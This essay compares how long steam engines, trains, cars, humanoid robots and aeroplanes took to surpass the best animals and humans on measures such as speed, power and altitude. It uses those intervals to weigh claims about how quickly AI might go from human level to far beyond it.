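# How long machines took to surpass the best animals and humans, and what this says about AI

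## What is being timed, and why it is compared with AI

The Wright brothers made the first controlled flights in a powered aeroplane in December 1903. Within about eight years, aeroplanes were faster in level flight than any bird whose speed has been reliably measured. Steam engines, cars and calculating machines developed in roughly the same way. The first machine was crude, years or decades of improvement led to one that beat the best animal or person on some measure, and the machines then kept improving.

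Some writers on artificial intelligence infer from this pattern that technology has no natural reason to stop at the biological level, and that once it reaches that level it soon far exceeds it. If AI does the same, it will be about as capable as people only briefly before it becomes far more capable. Whether the earlier cases support the claim that this happens soon depends on which period one measures.

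### How far and how fast

In *Plenty of Room Above Us*, Muehlhauser (2011) argued that machines could far surpass human intelligence, and later introductions still follow the form of his argument. He held that human intelligence stopped where it did because neurons fire slowly and a skull has to fit through the birth canal, which have little to do with any limit on thought itself. Machines face neither constraint. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second at most, while machines can send them at roughly the speed of light, about four million times as fast. A computer can also fill a building, and it can run long chains of steps one after another, whereas a brain has time for only a hundred or so in any quick computation. Machines had already far surpassed people in arithmetic, and Muehlhauser saw no reason in principle why they could not do so by a similar margin in general reasoning.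 He called the human level "a minor pit stop" and quoted the novelist Vernor Vinge, who answered "Yes, but only briefly" when asked whether computers would ever be as smart as humans.

Nearly all of that argument is about how far machines can go. A four-million-fold advantage in signal speed is a good reason to think the limit is high, but we can't derive a number of years from it or from the width of the birth canal. The word "briefly" makes a claim about years, so it needs separate support.

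More recent introductions also go from how far machines surpass us to how quickly they do it. *Human-level is not the limit*, an article from the educational website AISafety.info, opens with skyscrapers much larger than people, bulldozers much stronger and aeroplanes much faster, but gives no dates for these comparisons. It ends by saying that superintelligence (AI that hugely outperforms people in many important domains) could come "a short time after AI reaches human level". Two of the advantages it lists for AI do concern speed, though the skyscraper and the bulldozer are not evidence for either. The computing power that trains a model can afterwards run huge numbers of copies, so there would be many copies of the first human-level system from the start. A system that can edit its own code might also improve faster as it goes.

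*The Problem* (2025) links the two claims more closely. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. MIRI argues that AI progress does not stop at the human level, and that human-level generality would probably lead to superintelligence quickly. It offers some evidence about timing from the board game Go. Within a year, MIRI notes, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest, and one program, AlphaGo Zero, went from knowing nothing about the game to playing far better than any human in three days. Both figures are striking, but the year covers only professional-level play and leaves out the time Go programs spent at amateur level. The three days are the length of one training run, which came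 after decades of other people's work on Go programs.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Sotala separates the question of how much more capable than humans AI could become from the question of how easily, in time and resources, it could get there. He considers an argument that AI could not go far beyond human ability because the world is hard to predict. On this argument, past some point a more intelligent system needs exponentially more resources to weigh the growing number of possibilities, so extra intelligence brings little benefit. Sotala accepts that such limits exist, but replies that they give no reason to think that humans are already close to them or that AI must take a long time to go from below human level to above it. He concludes that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence and, more cautiously, that a rapid rise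 to significant real-world capabilities "cannot be ruled out". The speed matters because people would need to prepare very differently for an AI that becomes powerful before anyone can react than for one that improves gradually over many decades.

### Three intervals

In this report, the *first working machine* is the earliest artifact that performs a function, however badly. The *biological benchmark* is the best recorded performance by an animal or a person on a stated measure. The *overtaking time* is the number of years from the first working machine to the first machine that beats the benchmark.

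For human skills, the *human range* is the span from a beginner to the best person alive, and the *crossing time* is the number of years a technology takes to pass from the bottom of that range to the top. A convenient definition of "far beyond" is ten times the benchmark, where the measure allows it. The *tenfold time* is the number of years from overtaking the benchmark to reaching ten times its value.

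Aeroplanes and chess programs show how much these quantities can differ. The chess dates come from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence on the future of AI. The dates are based on Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected score between them. A beginner is rated about 800, and the human record is 2,882.

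| | Aeroplanes, by speed | Chess programs, by Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| First working machine | 1903 | 1957 |
| Machine at human beginner's level | does not apply | 1957 |
| Machine beats the benchmark | 1911 | 2006 |
| Machine at ten times the benchmark | 1947, with a rocket plane | has no meaning |
| Overtaking time | about 7 years | about 49 years |
| Crossing time | does not apply | about 49 years |
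| Tenfold time | about 36 years | has no meaning |

Aeroplanes overtook birds in seven years, then needed about five times as long to become ten times as fast, so the first period was a poor guide to the second. In chess the overtaking time and the crossing time happen to be the same, because the first complete program seems to have played like a beginner from the start, though AI Impacts warns that its sources for the early ratings are weak. A machine that spent its first thirty years below any human beginner would have a long overtaking time but might still have a short crossing time.

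The question about AI concerns the crossing time and the tenfold time. People who study it speak of a *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* describes the crossing part as the time AI would take to get from a normal human level to Einstein's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts whole takeoffs by their length. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion guide to his book *Superintelligence*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. All of these begin at human level. The familiar engineering examples mostly give an overtaking time, if they give any, and that period ends at about the point where a takeoff would begin.

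Birds and aeroplanes also appear in a separate debate about when AI will reach human level, rather than what happens afterwards. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* presents an argument about whether engineers must understand how birds soar and steer, or how brains work, before they can build a machine that matches them.

### Steady growth, and scales that have no ratios

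When performance grows at a steady percentage rate, one short formula gives every interval. Let *g* be the yearly growth rate and *R* the ratio to be covered, that is, the level at the end divided by the level at the start. After *T* years performance has multiplied by e^(*gT*). Setting that equal to *R* and solving for *T* gives

T = ln(R) / g

where ln is the natural logarithm. (Strictly, *g* is the continuously compounded rate. If performance rises by a fraction *r* each year, *g* is ln(1 + *r*), which is nearly the same number when *r* is small.)

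Suppose the first model of a hypothetical digging machine shifts a fifth as much earth in an hour as the strongest labourer, who shifts four times as much as a beginner. The machines improve at *g* = 0.08, or about 8% a year. The overtaking time is then ln(5)/0.08, or about 20 years. The crossing time is ln(4)/0.08, or about 17 years, and the tenfold time is ln(10)/0.08, or about 29 years.

Suppose the first model had shifted half as much as the strongest labourer. The overtaking time drops to ln(2)/0.08, or under nine years, but the tenfold time is still 29 years because the machines improve at the same rate. So a short overtaking time can mean rapid progress, or only that the first machine was already fairly good. The Wrights' first aeroplane was already fairly good, since they estimated its airspeed on the first flight at about 50 km/h, a little under half the top speed of the fastest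 measured bird.

The formula assumes steady growth. The tenfold time will be longer if *g* falls after the machine passes the benchmark, and shorter if *g* rises, perhaps because AI systems speed up AI research. Still, the formula shows what someone has to believe to use the length of one stage to estimate the length of the next.

It also needs a scale on which ratios are meaningful. Elo chess ratings are not such a scale, because only the differences between them matter. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change the ratio between any two unequal ratings without changing any prediction. Ten times the human record is 28,820, which does not correspond to any standard of play. A lead of 400 rating points predicts about ten game points scored for every one conceded, but this is a ratio of results against a particular opponent, and few people would call it playing ten times as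 well. Percentage scores on tests have a zero, but they stop at 100%, so no score can be ten times 60%.

One way around the problem is to use the spread among people as the yardstick. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model of AI progress, defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. This definition uses only differences between scores, so it needs neither a zero point nor ratios. But it is sensitive to who counts as the median professional. In chess, AI Impacts cites a rating of 2,200 for professional level. The human record is 682 points higher, at 2,882, so the required rating would be twice that gap above the record, or 4,246. The best program of July 2020, rated 3,558, would have fallen well short despite being far stronger than any person.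 If the median professional were rated 2,500 instead, the required rating would be 3,646, and the same program would have missed it by only 88 points.

### The choices behind any interval

Three choices fix the length of any of these intervals: the first machine, the measure and the benchmark.

The choice of first machine can matter most, because early candidates are often obscure or did only part of the job. Counting the hot-air balloon of 1783 as the first working flying machine adds 120 years to the overtaking time for flight. A balloon drifts with the wind, which is a fair reason to exclude it, but anyone who does so has to argue for that choice.

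Speed in level flight is only one thing that birds do well. Scientific American's *This Super Speedy Bird Barely Stops to Sleep* describes sensors on Swedish swifts that showed the birds in the air for 99% of their ten-month nonbreeding season, and an airspeed record doesn't show how machines compare on time aloft. Choosing a measure is harder for intelligence. Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, objects to the picture of a single ladder with animals on the lower rungs, people above them and machines climbing past. AI Impacts, which does try to time AI's progress, concedes in *The range of human intelligence* that no general measure of performance is meaningful across all possible minds. If so, there is a separate date for each measure on which AI passes people, and nobody can recover some of those dates. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* set out to time programs from the worst performance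 to average human skill and on to superhuman skill, but largely gave up the attempt, partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts.

The benchmark can also change. The figure for the fastest bird comes from *How swift are swifts Apus apus?* (Henningsson, Johansson and Hedenström, 2010), which used a pair of high-speed cameras to film common swifts during "screaming parties", the birds' fast social flights. The fastest swift reached 31.1 metres per second, about 112 km/h. By that measure aeroplanes overtook birds in 1911, though nobody had the figure at the time. Measured against the swifts' average speed in those flights, 20.9 metres per second, aeroplanes were ahead by August 1909. Human benchmarks can shift because people learn from machines. AI Impacts suspects that the chess record would be lower if the best players had not learned from programs.

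Even in chess, where the records are unusually good, such choices can change the result by more than a decade. AI Impacts counts from 1957, but one chart that it considered less reliable shows a machine above beginner level around 1950. It counts to 2006, when a program's rating first exceeded the best human rating. Many people would instead choose 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Depending on the dates chosen, computers took 40 to 56 years to go from beginner level to better than the best human.

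## Engine power and speed on land

The steam engine overtook muscle in total power almost at once, but took a century to overtake it in power for a given weight. Trains and cars came later and used engines that other people had already developed, and their speeds were much better documented. Running robots passed the best human runners only in 2026, about half a century after the first humanoid robot walked.

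### Engines against muscle

In 1698 Thomas Savery patented a steam pump that had no piston. Steam filled a metal vessel, cold water poured over the outside condensed it, and the resulting vacuum drew water up from below. More steam then pushed the water out at the top. Historians usually put the pump's output at about one horsepower, or 746 watts. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, which had a piston and drove a mine pump through a rocking beam, produced about five horsepower.

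Visualizing Energy's *How the power of machines transformed the world* gives the maximum sustained power of a person as 50 to 100 watts, and that of horses, oxen and water buffalo as 400 to 800 watts. Savery's pump therefore produced about as much power as ten people and roughly as much as one strong horse, while Newcomen's engine produced about as much as six average draft animals. For total power, the overtaking time is zero against a person and at most 14 years against a horse. Ten times the power of the strongest draft animal is about 11 horsepower. John Smeaton's enlarged Newcomen engines of the 1770s produced 40 or more, so the tenfold time was about 60 years at most.

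Total power is an easy test, though. A mine owner who wanted more power could harness more horses, and seven of them would have outworked Newcomen's engine. Steam engines also weren't the first machines to pass the test. Waterwheels and windmills had replaced muscle on a large scale long before, and according to Visualizing Energy, their capacities were far greater than those of people and animals. Roman-era writers mention water-powered grain mills as early as the first century BC. Counting from those mills puts the first working machine some 1,700 years before Savery's, but nobody recorded how powerful the earliest wheels were. Steam mainly added a choice of location, since a mill with a steam engine no longer needed a river.

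Power per kilogram is a harder test, and it is the one that matters for a machine that has to carry its own engine. If a labourer weighs 70 kg and a draft horse 600 kg, the average outputs of 75 and 600 watts both come to about one watt per kilogram. To match that, Newcomen's whole engine would have had to weigh less than four tonnes. It almost certainly weighed more, with a boiler full of water, a brass cylinder over two metres tall and a beam so heavy that the wall of the engine house had to support it. The University of Houston's *Inventing Speed* describes the steam engine as evolving throughout the eighteenth century before James Watt improved its power for its weight enough that it might fit in a vehicle. (Watt himself wanted nothing to do with vehicles.)

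The performance of an early locomotive gives a rough date for the crossing. Robert Stephenson's Rocket, built in 1829, weighed 4.3 tonnes, and it hauled 12 tons up a slope of 1 in 96 at 20 km/h, or about 5.6 metres per second. The engine and its load together weighed about 16,500 kg, so the power needed just to lift them was

P = 16,500 × 9.81 × 5.6 / 96 ≈ 9,400 watts

where 9.81 is the acceleration due to gravity. Friction would add to this. Even without it, the Rocket was producing about 2.2 watts per kilogram of locomotive, twice what a horse sustains. Steam had therefore passed muscle on this measure by 1829 at the latest, 117 years after Newcomen's engine. An earlier locomotive may have got there first.

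Animals can produce far more power in short bursts. Wilson, Lowe and colleagues (2013), in *Locomotion dynamics of hunting in wild cheetahs*, fitted five cheetahs in Botswana with collars containing satellite positioning and motion sensors, and calculated the power the animals put into accelerating. Averaged over a stride, this power often exceeded 100 watts per kilogram of body weight. The team calculated 25 watts per kilogram for Usain Bolt's world-record 100 metres, and cited 30 for polo horses and 60 for racing greyhounds.

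| | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Person or draft animal, steady work | about 1 |
| Rocket, 1829, climbing, friction ignored | 2.2 |
| Karl Benz's petrol engine, 1886, engine alone | about 5 |
| Usain Bolt, sprinting | 25 |
| Polo horse, burst | 30 |
| La Jamais Contente, 1899, complete electric racing car | 34 |
| Mors, 1902, complete petrol racing car | about 45 |
| Greyhound, burst | 60 |
| Cheetah, burst | over 100 |

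The Mors produced well over ten watts per kilogram, so the tenfold time against sustained muscle power was at most 73 years. Even the racing cars of 1902 produced less power per kilogram than a sprinting cheetah, so the overtaking time on that benchmark, counted from Newcomen's engine, is at least 190 years. The engine the Wright brothers flew with in 1903 produced about 12 horsepower from some 80 kg, or roughly 110 watts per kilogram, but that figure counts only the engine's weight, while the cheetah's counts the whole animal.

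### Trains, horses and cheetahs

Richard Trevithick's locomotive of 1804 hauled iron along a Welsh tramway at about walking pace. In 1829 the directors of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, who had originally planned to use cables and stationary engines, still doubted that locomotives were the best way to pull their trains. That October they held a competition at Rainhill, which required each engine to pull three times its own weight at an average of at least 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). Only the Rocket finished, averaging 12 miles per hour (19 km/h) and reaching 30 (48 km/h).

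Locomotives probably passed the racehorse during the 1830s, though people often date the end of the horse's supremacy to these trials. A racehorse gallops at about 19 metres per second, or 68 km/h, according to figures that Wilson and colleagues cite, and the Rocket was slower than that. The trials are a fair date for ordinary travel, because coaches were much slower than racehorses. The University of Houston quotes an American diarist of 1844 who missed the "heavy post-coaches" and their six miles an hour.

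The cheetah is the fastest land animal, and popular accounts often put its speed at 70 miles per hour (113 km/h). Craig Sharp, a British athletics coach, doubted that figure and tested it in Kenya in 1965. According to Times Higher Education, he released a female cheetah 18 metres before the start of a 220-yard course, had her chase a Land Rover trailing meat, and timed her with a stopwatch as she broke strands of wool at each end. Guinness World Records' *Fastest mammal on land* gives the average of three runs as 103.5 km/h. The wild cheetahs in Botswana were slower, with a best speed of 25.9 metres per second (93 km/h) in 367 runs. Their average top speed was 14.9 metres per second, which they usually held for a second or two.

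Sharp's figure is the best measured performance, so it is the benchmark here. The first trains to pass it were express locomotives of a class that Daniel Gooch designed for the Great Western Railway. The main batch entered service from 1847, and one of them reached 78.2 miles per hour (125.9 km/h) in a run that railway histories usually date to about 1850. The overtaking time was therefore about 46 years, give or take a few. The choice of cheetah figure makes no difference, because 125.9 km/h exceeds the wild, captive and popular figures.

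Over longer distances, the train's lead was already much larger. In 1852 the daily express from London averaged 95 km/h to Swindon, more than 120 km away. The longest cheetah run that Wilson and colleagues recorded was 559 metres.

Trains have never reached ten times the cheetah's speed, which would be 1,035 km/h. Japan's magnetically levitated test train reached 603 km/h in 2015, a little under six times the cheetah's speed. Rocket sleds have gone much faster on rails, but they are test rigs rather than trains. The tenfold time for trains is therefore still unknown, but it exceeds 175 years. Top speed rose by about 4.6% a year between the Rocket and Gooch's express engines, a rate that would give a tenfold increase in 50 years, but it rose by less than 1% a year from 1850 to 2015.

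### Cars, and where to start the clock

Karl Benz built his first petrol car in 1885 and patented it in January 1886. It could do about 16 km/h. On 29 April 1899 the Belgian engineer Camille Jenatzy drove the car La Jamais Contente at 105.88 km/h near Paris, becoming the first driver to beat Sharp's cheetah. The overtaking time was about 13 years.

Much of the gain came in a few months. Jenatzy wanted to sell electric carriages in Paris, and his rival was the carriage-maker Jeantaud, whose cars Gaston de Chasseloup-Laubat drove. In December 1898 Chasseloup-Laubat set the first official record, 63.15 km/h. In January 1899 the two men raised it three times, passing the speed of a racehorse, and in March Chasseloup-Laubat reached 92.78 km/h, half a kilometre per hour slower than the fastest wild cheetah in Botswana. Jenatzy's run in April beat both the wild cheetah and Sharp's captive one. His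 margin over the captive cheetah was only 2.4 km/h, and Sharp had timed it to the nearest tenth of a second, which makes a difference of about 1.5 km/h over a seven-second run. Cars did not beat the popular figure of 70 miles per hour for the cheetah until April 1902.

The start date makes a much bigger difference. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam wagon to haul cannon for the French army. It moved at walking pace and had to stop often to raise steam, but it was a self-propelled road vehicle. If it counts as the first working machine, the overtaking time for cars is 130 years, ten times as long as when counting from Benz's car. Trevithick built steam road carriages before he turned to rails, and counting from the first of them, in 1801, gives 98 years.

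One argument for starting with Benz is that modern cars descend from his car and not from Cugnot's. But La Jamais Contente was electric and did not descend from Benz's car. If the count starts with Benz because he built the first practical petrol car, it should end with a petrol car too. The first to beat the cheetah in an official record was the Mors that William K. Vanderbilt drove at 122 km/h in August 1902, which gives an interval of 16 years. If all powered land vehicles are counted together, the interval runs from Cugnot in 1769 to Gooch's trains in about 1850, or roughly 81 years.

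### Parts that other people had already developed

Most of what Benz's car needed already existed. Its engine used the four-stroke cycle that Nikolaus Otto had made practical in 1876, its wire-spoked wheels were like those of contemporary cycles, and it could use existing roads. Jenatzy could also use existing batteries, electric motors and Michelin tyres. Trevithick's locomotive drew on a century of steam engines and ran on rails that an ironworks had laid for horse-drawn wagons. Counting from Savery's pump instead of Trevithick's locomotive would lengthen the time for rail from 46 years to about 150.

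Cugnot had much less existing technology to build on than Benz did. Watt patented a more efficient engine in the same year as Cugnot's wagon, and the high-pressure engines that made locomotives practical came some thirty years later. Both men's first vehicles were crude, but by 1886, trains had been carrying people at 126 km/h for more than three decades. Nobody had yet fitted a road vehicle with a light engine powerful enough to reach that speed. Much of the progress from 1886 to 1899 was therefore catching up with what trains could already do.

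A short overtaking time may therefore mean only that a machine's builders assembled parts that others had spent a century developing. This fast progress tends to end once the machine is as good as its parts allow. After that, it improves only as fast as other industries improve the parts. The same caution applies to an AI system that passes people at a task soon after researchers first attempt it, if researchers had already developed its methods on other tasks.

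### From the cheetah's speed to ten times it

Car speeds increased more slowly after 1899. Richard Noble's jet car Thrust2 reached 1,019 km/h over a measured mile in 1983, 16 km/h short of ten times the cheetah's speed. Andy Green passed that mark on 25 September 1997, when he drove its successor, ThrustSSC, at 1,149 km/h. Cars thus took 98 years to go from the cheetah's speed to ten times that speed, more than seven times the overtaking time.

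The choice of cheetah does matter for the tenfold time. Ten times the speed of the fastest wild cheetah is 932 km/h. Art Arfons reached 928 km/h on 7 November 1965, and Craig Breedlove passed the mark eight days later at 967 km/h. This benchmark gives a tenfold time of 67 years, which is 32 years shorter than if the cheetah's speed is taken to be 10 km/h higher.

Top speed grew about 14% a year from Benz's 16 km/h to Jenatzy's 105.88 km/h, according to the growth formula from the previous section, then slowed to 2.4% a year from Jenatzy to ThrustSSC. At the earlier rate, a tenfold increase takes 16 years. A forecaster in 1899 who assumed that rate would continue would have expected cars to reach ten times the cheetah's speed during the First World War.

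Part of the reason is physical. At high speed most of the resistance comes from the air, and it grows roughly with the square of the speed. Power is force times speed, so the power needed grows with the cube:

P ∝ v³

The power a car needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a car of the same size and shape needs about a thousand times the power to go ten times as fast. La Jamais Contente's motors drew about 50 kilowatts. ThrustSSC's two jet engines produced 223 kilonewtons of thrust, which amounts to 76 megawatts at its final record speed of 341 metres per second (1,228 km/h), set in October 1997. That is about 1,500 times the power for 11.6 times the speed, and 11.6 cubed is about 1,560. The close match is partly luck, since the cars differed in size and shape and ThrustSSC was travelling faster than sound, but the cube law accounts for most of the difference in power.

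Progress over the same century of engineering looks slow or fast depending on whether we measure speed or power. The speed of record cars grew 2.4% a year, but their power grew about 7%. Henry Segrave's 1927 Sunbeam, which its makers advertised as having 1,000 horsepower, had well over ten times the 68 horsepower that La Jamais Contente had 28 years earlier. To compare cars with AI, we would have to decide whether an AI's capability is more like a car's speed or its engine power.

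Record cars also kept using parts from other industries. From the mid-1920s, most record-breakers had aircraft engines, including the Liberty engine in J. G. Parry-Thomas's Babs and the two Sunbeam Matabele engines in Segrave's car. Breedlove switched to a jet engine in 1963. ThrustSSC used Rolls-Royce Speys, a type of engine that powered fighter aircraft. No wheel-driven car has held the outright record since 1964, when Donald Campbell's Bluebird reached 649 km/h. If only wheel-driven cars count, like Benz's and Jenatzy's, cars have not reached ten times the cheetah's speed.

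### Walking and running robots

Engineers took much longer to build machines that run as people do than to build wheeled vehicles, which do not have to balance on legs. WABOT-1, which researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo completed in 1973, is usually named as the first full-sized humanoid robot to walk. It took many seconds for each step. The first humanoids to run, with both feet briefly off the ground, came from Sony and Honda in 2003 and 2004. Honda's ASIMO could run at 3 km/h at the time.

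Beijing held the first half marathon for humanoid robots on 19 April 2025. Twenty teams entered, and the winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025). That is about 7.9 km/h, a slow jog. Tiangong Ultra's team changed its batteries three times, according to Zhao's *Chinese humanoid robot completes half-marathon in 2 hours 40 minutes* (2025). Only six teams finished. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) describes operators guiding the robots throughout the race.

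A year later, on 19 April 2026, a robot called Lightning, built by the Chinese electronics company Honor, steered itself through the same event in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Jacob Kiplimo had set the human record of 57:20 in Lisbon six weeks earlier. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) reports that a second Lightning, under remote control, finished in 48:19, but the organisers gave the title to the autonomous one. The robots ran in separate lanes from the human runners. The winner fell near the end and people helped it up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026).

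The overtaking time for the half marathon is 53 years counting from WABOT-1, or 22 years counting from Sony's running robot. The crossing time is only about a year. In 2025 the best robot was about as fast as an untrained person who jogs the whole way, and in 2026 the best robot ran the distance faster than any human ever has. The 2025 winner could not finish on one set of batteries, so by a stricter standard it might not count as reaching even a beginner's level, which would make the crossing time even shorter.

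On 22 August 2026, at the opening of the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, beating Usain Bolt's 2009 time of 9.58, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). By 25 August, Tiangong Ultra had run 8.86 and Lightning 8.94, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026). Reuters' *Robot Olympics ends with humanoid's 8.64-second 100m* (2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra won the final the next day in 8.64 seconds. It had already won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, almost five seconds faster than Wayde van Niekerk's human record of 43.03, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* reports that robots also beat the human marks in the 1,500 metres and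 the high jump, but that the human records stand because the robots competed in their own categories and conditions.

Tiangong Ultra ran the 100 metres very differently from Bolt. Geo News' *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026), a republished Reuters article, compares the two using race video and expert comment. Bolt reacted to the gun in 0.146 seconds and pushed off from starting blocks. In its first record run, the robot stood upright and waited almost a full second before it moved. Iain Hunter, a sport scientist at Brigham Young University, estimates that Bolt would have reached the five-metre mark nearly two seconds ahead of it. The robot made up the time with short, very fast steps, more than 50 to Bolt's 41, and it did not tire in the last 20 metres as human sprinters do. It could not stop itself and crashed into a padded wall at the end of the run,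 so Bolt would have won a test of running 100 metres and then stopping safely. The cheetahs in Botswana could also brake well, slowing by as much as 4 metres per second in a single stride.

A four-legged robot passed Bolt much earlier. In 2012 Boston Dynamics' Cheetah ran at 45.5 km/h on a treadmill, slightly above Bolt's top speed. A boom steadied it, and a pump beside the treadmill supplied its power. No legged robot is close to the speed of a real cheetah. According to TechSpot's *Unitree shows off its new Superman robot* (2026), the Chinese robot maker Unitree says its newest humanoid reached 12.66 metres per second. That is less than half the speed of Sharp's cheetah.

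Robots also used borrowed parts, so borrowing can only partly explain short overtaking times. Engineers in 1973 already had electric motors and batteries, and they had much better ones by 2003. But they could not take from another industry a way to keep two legs balanced at speed, or motors light and strong enough to swing those legs several times a second. In the Reuters article on Geo News, the developer of Tiangong Ultra lists a lighter torso and waist, and improvements to the motors, range of movement and control software. Borrowed parts lead to a short overtaking time only if they solve the hard part of the problem. They mostly did for a car on a road but not for running robots, whose overtaking time was about four times as long as the one from Benz to Jenatzy.

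### The intervals for power and land speed

| Machine | Measure and benchmark | Start | Overtaking date | Tenfold date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines | Total power, one draft animal (up to 800 W) | 1698 or 1712 | by 1712 (0 to 14 years) | by the 1770s (about 60 years at most) |
| Engines | Power per kilogram, steady muscle (about 1 W/kg) | 1712 | by 1829 (117 years at most) | by 1902 (73 years at most) |
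| Trains | Top speed, racehorse (68 km/h) | 1804 | probably the 1830s (about 30 years) | not reached |
| Trains | Top speed, cheetah (103.5 km/h) | 1804 | about 1850 (46 years) | not reached (over 175 years) |
| Cars, from Benz | Top speed, cheetah | 1886 | April 1899 (13 years) | September 1997 (98 years) |
| Cars, from Cugnot | Top speed, cheetah | 1769 | April 1899 (130 years) | September 1997 (98 years) |
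| Humanoid robots | Half marathon, human record (57:20) | 1973 | April 2026 (53 years) | not reached |
| Humanoid robots | 100 metres, human record (9.58 s) | 1973 | August 2026 (53 years) | not reached |
| Humanoid robots | Top speed, cheetah | 1973 | not reached (over 53 years) | not reached |

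## Aircraft and birds

Aeroplanes flew faster than any bird in level flight about seven years after the Wright brothers' first flight in December 1903. They took more than twenty years to fly higher than any bird and about forty to fly further without stopping. No aeroplane has yet stayed in the air as long as a common swift. These times are all measured from the same first flight, so they differ because of the ability being compared.

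### Level speed

The fastest swift that Henningsson and colleagues filmed reached 112.0 km/h. Alfred Leblanc fell just short of that speed on 12 April 1911, when he set an official record of 111.8 km/h in a Blériot monoplane. Édouard Nieuport became the first pilot to beat the swift on 11 May 1911, when he flew at 119.8 km/h, 7.4 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight. New Atlas gives the swift's speed as 111.6 km/h, which would mean that Leblanc had already beaten it.

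Henningsson's *Always on the wing* (2010), the doctoral thesis that includes the full study of the swift's speed, describes 25 passes filmed on a single day in June 2008, with an average track of about two metres. It puts the possible error in the speed at up to 12%, mostly because the two cameras were not perfectly synchronised. The true speed could therefore be anywhere from 98 to 125 km/h. Pilots were breaking the speed record so often that aeroplanes passed the lower figure in July 1910 and the higher one in June 1911, so the error changes the date when they overtook the swift by less than a year.

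These speeds were reached in sprints, whereas swifts on migration average about 10 metres per second (36 km/h). The Wrights' aeroplane flew faster than that through the air on its first day. The white-throated needletail, a larger relative of the common swift, may sprint much faster than the common swift does. A handbook gives its speed as 47 metres per second (169 km/h), though Henningsson notes that no details of the method are available. If the figure is right, aeroplanes did not overtake birds until July 1912.

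The fastest flying animal may be a bat. For *Airplane tracking documents the fastest flight speeds recorded for bats* (2016), McCracken, Safi and colleagues glued half-gram radio transmitters to seven Brazilian free-tailed bats in Texas. They followed one bat a night from a light aircraft and noted its position every few minutes. Over the fastest stretch, a bat flew at 44.5 metres per second, or 160 km/h. Using that speed would move the date when aircraft overtook flying animals to 22 February 1912, when Jules Védrines flew at 161 km/h.

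There is good reason to doubt the bat's speed. When McCracken and colleagues tested the method on a car, the positions were off by about 90 metres on average, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 139 to 195 km/h for the bat. They also measured speed over the ground, which a tailwind would have raised. They found no sign that the prevailing winds explained the fast stretches, but could not rule out local gusts. Still, aeroplanes passed the top of that interval in September 1913, so the overtaking time for level speed is under ten years whichever animal we choose.

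### Dives

Peregrine falcons dive much faster than any of these animals fly in level flight. The record usually quoted is 389 km/h, though New Atlas gives 300 km/h, and the studies that Henningsson cites measured a little over 180 km/h. Aeroplanes passed 180 km/h in level flight in September 1913, 300 km/h in October 1920 and 389 km/h in November 1923. They therefore took between 10 and 20 years to overtake the falcon, depending on which dive speed is used.

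This compares a falling bird with a machine that has to hold its speed under its own power. A dive is driven mainly by gravity, and its top speed depends on the object's weight and shape and the density of the air. Even a person can fall faster than a peregrine dives. In 1960 Joseph Kittinger reached 988 km/h, two and a half times the peregrine's record, after stepping off a balloon 31 km up. A fairer test would compare the falcon with diving aeroplanes, which probably passed it before 1923, but the official records cover only level flight.

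### Altitude

On 29 November 1973, an airliner hit a Rüppell's vulture over Abidjan, Ivory Coast. *Collision between a vulture and an aircraft* (1974) gives the altitude as 37,000 feet (11,278 metres), which the pilot recorded shortly after the collision. The collision shut down one engine, but the plane landed safely. The American Museum of Natural History identified the species from the bird's remains, five whole feathers and 15 partial ones.

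Joseph Sadi-Lecointe had come within 133 metres of that height in October 1923. This Day in Aviation lists Jean Callizo's 12,066 metres, set in October 1924, as the official record in January 1926. If Callizo's flight counts, aeroplanes passed the vulture after 20.8 years. But he later lost several higher records for falsifying the readings of his barograph, which recorded his altitude. One of these was a supposed 40,820 feet in 1926, which TIME still listed in 1927 as the highest anyone had flown.

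A safer date is July 1927. On 4 July, Carleton Champion of the US Navy flew a seaplane to 37,995 feet (11,581 metres), according to Patriots Point's *Naval Aviator Sets World Altitude Record 1927*. Three weeks later he reached 11,727 metres in a landplane. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), which certifies aviation records, lists the second flight as a world altitude record in *C. C. Champion (USA)*, so it had almost certainly stopped accepting Callizo's higher flight of 1924. The overtaking time is 23.5 years, counting to Champion's first flight.

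This benchmark comes from a single vulture flying far above its species' usual height. Guinness World Records' *Highest flying birds* notes that people rarely see the species above 6,000 metres. Aeroplanes passed that height in December 1913, so using it as the benchmark gives ten years instead of 23.5.

Aeroplanes have almost reached 112,780 metres, ten times the vulture's altitude. The rocket plane SpaceShipOne reached about 112,010 metres in October 2004, less than 1% short. Spacecraft go much higher, but they do not rely on wings to do so.

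### Non-stop distance

In October 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit with a satellite tag flew about 13,560 km from Alaska to Tasmania in 11 days. Godwits do not feed on these crossings, so the fair comparison is with aeroplanes that do not refuel in flight.

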